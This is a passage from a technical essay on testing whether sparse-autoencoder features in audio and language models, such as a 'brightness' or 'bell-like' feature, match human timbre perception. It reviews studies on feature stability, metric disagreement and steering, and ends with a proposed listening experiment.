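Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, asked how many dimensions are needed to model people's judgments of images. In each trial, people saw a reference image and two alternatives and chose the alternative closer to the reference. Their model represents each image as a cloud of possible positions in a space with $N$ dimensions, since the same image can give a slightly different impression each time. On each trial, it draws one position from each of the three clouds and picks the alternative whose position is closer to the reference's. Because the positions vary, the model can predict that 70% of people will choose one image, which a model with one fixed position per image cannot do.

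The researchers increased $N$ until the model reached 95% of its best performance above chance. About five dimensions were usually enough for two datasets with distortions such as blur and compression. A third dataset, whose images differed in content and layout, required about ten times as many.

These numbers also depend on what information the model receives. Zhao and colleagues built its positions from the activations of a vision network whose stages resemble areas of the primate visual system. On the third dataset, the model needed 8 dimensions and reached 75% accuracy with the earliest stage, compared with 96 dimensions and 85% accuracy with the last. The earliest stage needed fewer dimensions mostly because it lacks some of the information people use in their judgments, which extra dimensions cannot supply.

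The same may be true of timbre. Two or three dimensions could be enough for comparing twenty orchestral notes but far too few for comparing a bell with a distorted guitar or a voice. In the image study, a model fitted to one set of distortions predicted judgments of another set almost as well as a model fitted directly to that set, but it did much worse on the images that differed in content. So a feature that matches a dimension from orchestral notes has passed a test only for that kind of comparison, and it may fail with a wider range of sounds.

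With two dimensions, the model seemed to separate texture from colour. With more, Zhao and colleagues found the dimensions increasingly hard to describe. Their distance formula adds up the differences along each dimension, raised to a power $p$ that is fitted to the data. When $p$ is 2, this gives the straight-line distance, which stays the same when the axes are rotated. With other values, rotation can change the distance. For example, when $p$ is 1, a difference of 3 along one axis becomes 4.24 after a 45-degree rotation.

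### Whether the feature would appear again

A good match is less informative if the feature arose by chance in training. An SAE starts with random weights, and different random starts (seeds) can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for both the weights that detect the feature and the direction it stands for. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on a much smaller model, shared 42%.

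Features with no close match in the other SAE were often easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the closest feature in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A clear name is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older sparsity penalty than with a fixed limit of $k$ active features, which Singh and colleagues used. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds when $k$ was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. The bell-like feature came from an SAE with $k$ = 32, which is mildly encouraging, but the stability results come from language models and may not carry over to music.

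Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the language model GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often and mattered much less for reconstructing the model's activations. They mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

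The individual unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different SAEs learn different axes within a shared region, which is the same rotation problem that timbre spaces have. The region's effective size is about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing the region doesn't narrow down a concept very much.

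There is also evidence that common features are more stable than this suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, small SAEs should find the most common ones and larger SAEs should find them too. They tested this on two models that represent texts as lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text also shared 26% to 59% of their features.

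These results are compatible because the two studies examined different sets of features. Peng and colleagues tested whether features from small SAEs, which are mainly common ones, reappear in large SAEs. Paulo and Belrose compared large SAEs with each other, and these include many rare features. If this holds for music, a feature for a common quality such as brightness is more likely to be stable than one for a rarer quality such as bell-like tones.

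A researcher can check a feature by training several SAEs and looking for it in each, but the usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is too loose for timbre. It allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions are rarely that close, because most pairs are almost perpendicular. But if brightness and attack are perpendicular directions, a direction halfway between them would count as a match for both. It would be safer to compare how the features respond to the same sounds.

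### When the measures of interpretability disagree

Even stable features may not combine in a way that matches human judgments. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with typicality, people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper listed the SAE features each word activated in a language model, then measured the similarity of two words as the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either. If "bird" has 40 active features and "robin" has 50, with 30 in common, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

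Rankings based on this overlap barely correlated with human rankings of typicality. The model's ordinary activations failed too, so the SAE is not the only cause. The measure also ignores how strongly each feature is active, though typicality is a matter of degree, as is brightness. A dull and a bright trumpet note might activate the same features at different strengths, and a test that only counted active features would not distinguish them.

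Bolik and colleagues also added adjectives to nouns. Many of the features for "shovel" switched off for "yellow shovel", although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They point out that an SAE with a fixed limit on active features can't avoid this completely, because every new feature has to displace another. In music, adding drums or a singer to a recording of a bell could switch off a bell-like feature even if the bell remained audible. A feature's name may therefore not hold in a full mix if it was tested only on isolated notes.

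Researchers often use general measures of SAE quality instead of human judgments, but an SAE that scores well on one measure may score poorly on another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared seven measures on 27 combinations of SAE type, vision network and image collection. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and only one of those correlations was in the expected direction.

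Two of the measures were meant to capture interpretability itself. The monosemanticity score is based on how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, and the autointerpretability score on how well a feature's description predicts its activity. The SAE with the best monosemanticity score (0.106) had an autointerpretability score of only 0.16, while the SAE with the best autointerpretability score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001.

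These are averages over whole SAEs, so the two scores might agree better about individual features. The 27 combinations are also not independent, because they reuse the same networks and images. A small survey provides some evidence that the autointerpretability score tracks human judgment. The score's values for 14 images correlated at 0.62 with those from human participants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, and the survey covered only two features, for branches and water. For timbre, the safest conclusion is that a good score on one general measure is weak evidence that listeners would accept a feature's name.

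Averages can also hide the features that matter most. In hundreds of SAEs for language models, Zhang and Wang (2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*) found that the features contributing most to the total activity were harder to interpret and more often redundant. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input.

Comparing distances has a related problem when a network packs many features into fewer activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the usual distance-based comparisons then depend on the packing as well as on the features. If two networks each pack the same 10,000 features into 1,000 activations at random, their expected similarity score is only about 0.1. Two networks that share fewer features can score higher if they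 pack them less tightly. This is one more reason not to reject a brightness feature just because the whole model matches listeners' ratings poorly.

### Concepts spread over several features

Sometimes a concept has no feature of its own, even though the model contains the information. Lin and Xia found an example in musical key while looking for rings of 12 features linked by transposition. They expected features for a piece's home note, such as B flat in B flat major. A linear probe found a weak signal for it, but no SAE feature matched. Instead, one of their two music models had a ring of features that responded to chords on the fourth note of the scale, which is E flat in B flat major. A researcher who looked at only one of these features might well have called it "E flat chord" and missed its connection to key.

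Lin and Xia also showed that key can be worked out from chord features. A simple rule combining these features identified the key of 59% to 64% of pieces, depending on the collection, compared with 64% to 66% for a system built for the task. They suggest that a probe may sometimes construct a concept from other information rather than find it already represented. Similarly, a probe could read brightness from a mixture of features for flutes, cymbals and high notes, even if the model had no brightness feature.

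A concept can also lie along a curve. Suppose that five sounds, equally spaced from dull to bright, lie along a half circle in the activation space, and that three features point to its start, middle and end. The middle feature's activities are 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0, so its correlation with brightness is zero, even though it responds only to brightness. The start and end features have correlations of −0.89 and 0.89. A search for the best correlation would find these two and discard the middle one. Plotting the middle feature's activity against listeners' ratings would show that it is a feature for moderately bright sounds.

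Gerasimov and colleagues cite Usha Bhalla and colleagues, who argue that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of SAE features. In the half-circle example, five features could cover the curve just as well as three. SAEs trained with different seeds might then produce different features, each with a reasonable name, even though the model's representation of brightness stayed the same.

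Testing groups of features would avoid some of these errors, but it makes chance matches much more likely. On 16 sounds, the best of 16,384 random features typically explains about 68% of the variance along an axis. The best second feature explains about 70% of what remains, bringing the total to about 90% and the correlation to about 0.95. Fifteen features could fit almost any axis perfectly. Researchers therefore need to either choose a group for reasons unrelated to the ratings, as Lin and Xia did with transposition, or test it on many new sounds.

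### What "the timbre feature" can mean

No single feature can represent timbre as a whole. A feature gives one number per sound, which places all the sounds on a line. Three sounds that listeners judge to be 3, 4 and 5 apart don't fit on a line and need a plane. A feature labeled "timbre" must therefore represent something narrower. Zhang and Wang argue that asking for one feature per concept only makes sense after deciding how finely to divide the concepts. Timbre could be one concept, the two or three dimensions of a typical timbre space, or the 20 descriptions in Reymore and Huron's vocabulary.

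The feature may represent a single quality, such as brightness, in which case "brightness" would be a better name than "timbre". It could also be one of several features that represent timbre together. The group should then predict listeners' dissimilarity ratings for new sounds, and the name "timbre" would apply to the group. A claim about the group is less sensitive to the choice of axes, but making it means giving up on naming each feature.

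The bell-like feature in MusicGen may respond to one region of timbre, where several qualities occur together. Suppose a sound is bell-like exactly when it has a sharp attack, a long decay and partials that don't form a simple series. Suppose also that half of all sounds have each quality, independently of the others. A perfect bell-like feature would then correlate with each quality at only 0.38, and a researcher who compared it with one dimension at a time would probably reject it. A better test would include sounds with just two of the three qualities, such as a piano string that rings for a long time but has nearly harmonic partials. Listeners could judge whether those sounds are bell-like, and the feature should be active only on the ones they say are.

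## Experiments that change the sound or the feature

Qualities that often occur together, such as a sharp attack and a bright sound, are hard to separate by rating existing recordings. An experimenter can separate them by changing one and holding the others constant. Hearing researchers have done this to sounds since the 1970s, and interpretability researchers now do something similar to features. A convincing test of a timbre feature needs both methods, because changing a feature shows how it affects a model's output, but only listeners can judge how that output sounds.

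### Exchanging and building sounds

Grey interpreted the first axis of his timbre space as brightness. In 1978, he and Gordon tested this by exchanging spectral envelopes, the overall pattern of the partials' strengths, between the sounds in four pairs taken from his 16 sounds. McAdams explains that they chose pairs that differed mainly along this axis, such as the trumpet and the muted trombone. When listeners rated the modified set, the two sounds in each pair changed places on the axis.

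This is stronger evidence than the axis's high correlation with the centroid. A trumpet differs from a muted trombone in many ways, and several of them could have produced the correlation, whereas the experiment exchanged only the envelopes. But because it exchanged whole envelopes, we can't tell whether listeners responded to the centroid or to some other aspect of the envelope's shape.

Synthetic tones give more control. In 2005, Anne Caclin, Stephen McAdams, Bennett Smith and Suzanne Winsberg built tones that varied only in properties they chose beforehand. *Interactive processing of timbre dimensions* (Caclin, Giard and colleagues, 2007) reports that one set varied in attack time, centroid and spectral fine structure (here, how weak the even harmonics were). Listeners' ratings produced three dimensions, each closely matching one of these properties. Because the researchers had named the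 properties in advance, they could not search through descriptors for the best match afterwards, as Krimphoff did with Krumhansl's third axis.

Spectral flux affected the ratings less consistently. It had an effect in some sets of tones, but not when other properties varied too. A fair test of a "spectral flux" feature would therefore use sounds that differ in little besides spectral flux.

### Judging one quality while another varies

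Listeners may be unable to attend to one property and ignore another, even when the two have separate axes in a timbre space. Caclin and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 63 listeners in three groups of 21. Each group heard four tones that combined two values of one property with two values of another. The properties were attack time (15 or 100 milliseconds), centroid (3 or 4.5 times the fundamental, or about 930 or 1,400 Hz), and the level of the even harmonics (full strength or 10 decibels weaker).

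Listeners pressed one of two buttons to classify each tone by a single property, for instance as bright or dull. In some blocks of trials a second property, such as attack time, stayed constant, and in others it varied independently. Listeners responded more slowly when the second property varied, so they could not ignore it. This happened for all three pairs of properties, whichever property in the pair they were judging. The slowdown was largest for the centroid and the even harmonics, which are both properties of the spectrum.

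People also responded faster to tones that were both sharp and bright, or both slow and dull, than to the other two combinations. The researchers think this interaction arises at least partly in early stages of hearing, although the words they used to explain the task may have contributed.

Response times don't measure how bright a tone sounds, so the experiment doesn't prove that attack changes perceived brightness. But its results fit the finding by Saitis, Siedenburg and Reuter that a faster attack can make a sound seem brighter. A brightness feature that responds slightly to attack may therefore match listeners' judgments better than one that doesn't respond to it. A researcher who requires no response to attack could reject the better feature.

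### What listeners know about the source

Changing a sound can also change what people think produced it. *Acoustic and Categorical Dissimilarity of Musical Timbre* examined this with hybrid sounds that resembled instruments acoustically but had no obvious source. To make these, the researchers split sounds into 24 frequency bands, then made the bands of one sound rise and fall in level like those of another.

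Fifteen musicians first heard 14 recorded instruments and 70 hybrids, and chose a name for each from a list. On average, they identified 73% of the recordings correctly. For 29 of the hybrids, the most common answer was an instrument on the list, and for 23 of those, it was one the researchers had used to make the hybrid. Other hybrids were harder to identify.

The researchers kept the 14 least familiar hybrids for the main experiment. Twenty-four musicians rated pairs within a set of recordings, a set of hybrids, and a mixed set with seven of each. Another 24 musicians rated every pair in the mixed set in both orders. In both groups, the order reliably affected ratings only when a pair combined a recording with a hybrid. Listeners also agreed least on these pairs, with an average correlation between listeners of about 0.3. In the first group, the average correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8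 for the other kinds of pairs.

The order effect is good evidence that ratings depend on more than the two sounds' acoustic properties, because reversing a pair doesn't change either sound. Hearing one sound can affect how people hear the next, but this alone wouldn't explain why order mattered only for mixed pairs.

The evidence from the paper's statistical model is weaker. Adding facts about instrument families and how the instruments work raised the variance explained for the recordings from 79% to 88%. For example, the musicians rated the harp and trumpet as more different than the acoustic descriptors predicted. They may have been responding to their knowledge of the instruments, or to acoustic differences that the 34 descriptors missed. A more direct test would be to play the same sound to different people and tell them different things about its source.

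This matters for steering because steering can easily make a sound artificial. If listeners compare the steered sound with a natural recording, some may judge the quality the feature is supposed to change, while others judge how artificial it sounds.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it. Let $M$ be the model's score on a task. The first two measures are

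$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M_{\text{full}}}.$$

For $M_{\text{without}}$, researchers replace the feature's activity with a reference value, such as its average. For $M_{\text{only}}$, they leave the feature alone and replace everything else. Specificity compares the effect of removing the feature on the target task $B$ with its effects on all the tasks tested:

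$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s_B|}{\sum_{B'} |s_{B'}|},$$

where $s_{B'}$ is the average drop in the score on task $B'$, and the sum includes the target.

Suppose a model can tell which of two notes is brighter 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the feature removed, it is right 60% of the time. Necessity is then only $1 - 0.60/0.80 = 0.25$, even though the model has lost 20 of the 30 points it had above chance. With only the feature left, it is right 55% of the time, so sufficiency is 0.69, just above the 0.63 that guessing would give. Barez and colleagues advise comparing both results with those for random components of matched size, which would expose this problem.

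Specificity depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. If removing the feature lowers scores by 20 points on brightness, 10 on attack, 5 on pitch and 5 on loudness, specificity is 20/40, or 0.5. Leaving out the attack task raises it to 0.67, even though the feature hasn't changed. For a timbre feature, the comparison should include the qualities that most often occur with the one it is named after.

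The survey also describes an interchange test, which resembles Grey and Gordon's exchange of envelopes. Researchers take the feature's activity from a bright note and put it into the model while it processes a dull one. If the output had a centroid of 600 Hz for the dull note and 1,000 Hz for the bright one, and the exchange raised the first to 900 Hz, the feature would have carried over

$$\frac{900 - 600}{1{,}000 - 600} = 75\%$$

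of the difference.

A single feature is unlikely to be sufficient in an audio model. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports a sufficiency test on Qwen and Ultravox, two language models that accept sound. The researchers kept selected components and replaced the activations of all others with those from a contrasting input. They had to keep 20% of the components in Qwen and 10% in Ultravox to recover more than 80% of the original performance on a normalised scale. When they kept equal shares, the components chosen for audio generally recovered less than those chosen for text, which suggests that the models spread audio processing more widely than text processing.

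### Whisper and HuBERT

In *AudioSAE*, the most detailed study of SAE features in audio models, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two speech models. Whisper transcribes speech, and HuBERT learned by filling in hidden parts of recordings. Each SAE had 6,144 features and was trained on audio that was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

The researchers report that over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds. They counted two features as the same if the moments when both were active made up more than half of the moments when either was. The shares of HuBERT's features that had a match in an SAE with another seed were:

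| HuBERT layer | Tested on speech | Tested on music |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% |

The 50% figure therefore holds only for some layers, and agreement is lower on music than on speech in all five. The criterion is also fairly loose. Two features that are each active at 100 moments count as the same feature if they share 67 of them, even though each is active without the other at the remaining 33. A researcher who finds a timbre feature in an early layer has little reason to expect another training run to produce it.

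A second headline result is that erasing a concept requires removing only 19% to 27% of features. This is the range in which a classifier could barely recognise one vowel but still recognised the others well. Using recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet, Aparin and colleagues removed HuBERT features in order of how well each one distinguished the spoken letter "A", and retrained the classifier after each removal. The classifier could barely recognise "A" after they had removed 1,152 features (19%), but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone.

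The number of features that must be removed also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. The researchers prefer the unpenalized classifier because it can use any information that remains, but they acknowledge that it was unstable because there were more features than training recordings.

In the reverse experiment, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel accurately. One feature can therefore be a good detector of a concept even when hundreds of others carry information about it. If brightness works the same way, removing a well-named brightness feature might have almost no effect, which would be evidence that the feature is unnecessary but not that its name is wrong. These experiments measured what a separate classifier could predict from the features, so they don't show which features HuBERT itself relies on.

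Steering provides more direct evidence about the model. Whisper often detects speech in clips that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found 100 features that predicted these errors and shifted them in the opposite direction. The average rate of false detections across three collections fell from 37% to about 12%, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At three times the strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%. Steering at that strength would have seemed to work almost perfectly if only false detections had been measured.

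Part of the improvement came from the SAE itself, since passing the activations through it without changing any features lowered the average false detection rate to about 30%. A fair test therefore compares steered outputs with outputs produced with the SAE in place but no steering. Against that baseline, steering only the most predictive feature reduced false detections by at most 7 percentage points, even at the higher strength.

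Aparin and colleagues also compared features with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The recordings came from 19 people listening to 15 minutes of audiobooks. Of 1,000 features tested in each model, about 1% in Whisper and 1.5% in HuBERT correlated significantly with the signal at one electrode. The researchers corrected for the number of tests, so chance probably doesn't explain all of these matches. But many of the features were active mainly on particular vowels, and the brain responds to many changes when a vowel begins, including a rise in loudness. A correlation with EEG is therefore weak evidence about which quality of the sound a feature represents.

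### Accurate prediction without clear features

An SAE or similar tool can reproduce a model's activations very accurately even when its features are hard to name. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven frozen audio encoders, which are trained networks reused without changing their weights. One of their tools was the sparse transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the next layer's activations instead of reconstructing the current layer's.

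The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer. Yet in the small version of Whisper, the researchers found no connections between layers that were specific to a single class of sound. Across all the layers they tested, the correlation between explained variance and how specific the features were was only 0.123. Predicting the next layer well is therefore almost no evidence that the features have clear meanings.

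The researchers also corrupted the input sounds. Whisper's overall activations kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped activating, and the classifier's score fell more than with any other encoder. Checking only the overall activations would have suggested that the features still worked. A brightness feature could fail in the same way when a recording is noisy or steering has altered the sound.

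One version of CLAP concentrated the evidence for each label in about eight SAE features on average, while the speech models spread it over many more. A group of eight is small enough to test together, so CLAP may be a better place than Whisper to look for a compact group of timbre features. But the labels in the audit were classes of sound, and the evidence for a quality such as brightness could be spread over more features.

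### A proposed listening test

A researcher could combine both kinds of experiment by steering a feature and asking people to rate the resulting sounds. The design here is a proposal, not a published study. It tests a feature named "bright", but most of it would also work for other qualities.

The model has to produce sound, which rules out Whisper and HuBERT. An audio codec, like those Paek and colleagues studied, is convenient because it rebuilds a note that the researcher supplies, whereas a steered music generator might play different notes. The codec needs checking first. Aparin and colleagues abandoned EnCodec because their SAE found hardly more active features than EnCodec's activations had dimensions.

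The researcher takes one note from each of four instruments, all at the same pitch, and makes six versions of each:

- one that passes through the SAE without steering
- three with the feature raised by one, two and three equal steps, within the range it reaches on real recordings
- one steered in a random direction by the same amount as the largest step
- one steered in another random direction, with the strength adjusted in a pilot test until the change sounds as large as the largest step

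The version without steering is a better baseline than the original recording because listeners notice small side effects of processing. McAdams describes experiments in which people easily heard when resynthesis removed the faint noises at the start of a note or made all its partials rise and fall together. Using only sounds that have passed through the codec and SAE also avoids the mixed pairs on which musicians agreed poorly.

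Changes of equal size inside a model may not be equally audible, so the experiment needs two controls. One is a change of the same size in a random direction. If that change barely affects the sound, a larger effect from the feature shows only that the feature matters to the output. The other control is an equally audible change, which tests whether the kind of change also matters.

Next, the researcher matches the sounds in pitch and loudness. If steering has changed a note's pitch, discarding that instrument's whole set is safer than correcting the pitch, since the correction could also shift the spectrum. A few people can adjust the loudness of each sound to match a reference, as six experts did for the recordings and hybrids. The researcher should report the size of these adjustments, because if the "bright" feature made every note much louder before matching, its effect is not specific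 to brightness.

The 24 sounds make 276 pairs, which would take 55 to 80 minutes at the pace of the 1995 experiment. Each listener hears every pair once, and half of the listeners hear the two sounds in each pair in the opposite order. Nobody tells them which sounds are steered or mentions brightness.

### Predicting the distances

The researcher should write down in advance which distances will change. Suppose that a horn and a harpsichord differ by 3 units in brightness and 4 in attack, which puts them 5 apart, and that the harpsichord is brighter. The largest step should add 3 units of brightness. The alternative is that steering adds an equally noticeable but unrelated quality, such as a metallic buzz. The two explanations predict these distances:

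| Pair | Steering adds brightness | Steering adds a buzz |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsteered | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Steered horn, unsteered harpsichord | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Unsteered horn, steered harpsichord | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Both steered | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Steered horn, unsteered horn | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Comparing the steered horn with the unsteered horn cannot separate the explanations, even if listeners hear a larger change with every step. The most useful prediction is that the steered horn will move closer to the unsteered harpsichord, because damage to the sound would normally move the horn further away.

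About 30 listeners should be enough. In the 1995 experiment, the variance of ratings around the model's distances was about 3.3, so the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Detecting a fall of one point for a single pair of instruments, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% level, would require

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2.57}{1}\right)^2 \approx 52$$

listeners. Four instruments form six pairs, and averaging over them would reduce this to about nine if all the errors were independent. Thirty leaves room for errors that are related and for people who hear the sounds differently. The researcher should also examine each listener's results, because some latent classes in the 1995 experiment gave brightness much less weight than others.

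### What each outcome would mean

If the steered horn moves towards the harpsichord, the distance between the two steered sounds stays the same, and neither control produces this pattern, that would be good evidence that the feature changes the sound in the way its name implies. Listeners would still need to rate brightness directly in a second session, because dissimilarity ratings cannot show that "bright" is the right word. The correlational tests would also still be needed to show whether the feature is active on naturally bright sounds.

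If the size-matched control produces the same pattern as the feature, the experiment doesn't support the name. If the pattern appears for the first two steps but not the third, the strongest steering has probably damaged the sound, as it damaged Whisper's transcriptions. If the pattern appears for only one or two instruments, the feature needs a narrower name, such as "bright brass".

Steering might also change distances that should depend only on attack. The 2007 experiment gives reason to expect small changes of this kind from how listeners hear brightness, even if the feature doesn't affect attack. To identify the cause, the researcher could brighten the same notes with an ordinary equaliser until their centroids match those of the steered versions. If the equalised notes change the ratings in the same way, the cause is probably how people hear brightness. Otherwise, the feature probably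 affects attack too.

No audible change would be the hardest outcome to interpret, because the feature might track brightness without affecting the output, or other features might carry enough of the same information to compensate. Steering a group of features chosen in advance could distinguish these possibilities. Without that test, the feature might still detect brightness well, but there would be no evidence that the model uses it to produce bright sounds.

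A positive result would apply to single notes, and some differences are harder to hear in music. McAdams describes an experiment by Grey in which people compared original and simplified notes, either alone or within short musical patterns. As the patterns became more complex, listeners increasingly disregarded differences in articulation, while spectral differences remained easy to hear. The result would therefore probably hold up better in melodies for a brightness feature than for a sharp-attack feature.

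For the bell-like feature in MusicGen, the prediction would be that steering moves a plain synthesiser tone closer to several different bells, but not as close to a harpsichord, which has a sharp attack, or a cymbal, which sounds metallic. Because steering could also change the notes that MusicGen plays, the researcher would have to generate many clips and keep those with a single note at the right pitch. The researcher should fix the rule for choosing clips before anyone listens, since otherwise it would be easy to keep only the ones that happen to sound like bells.
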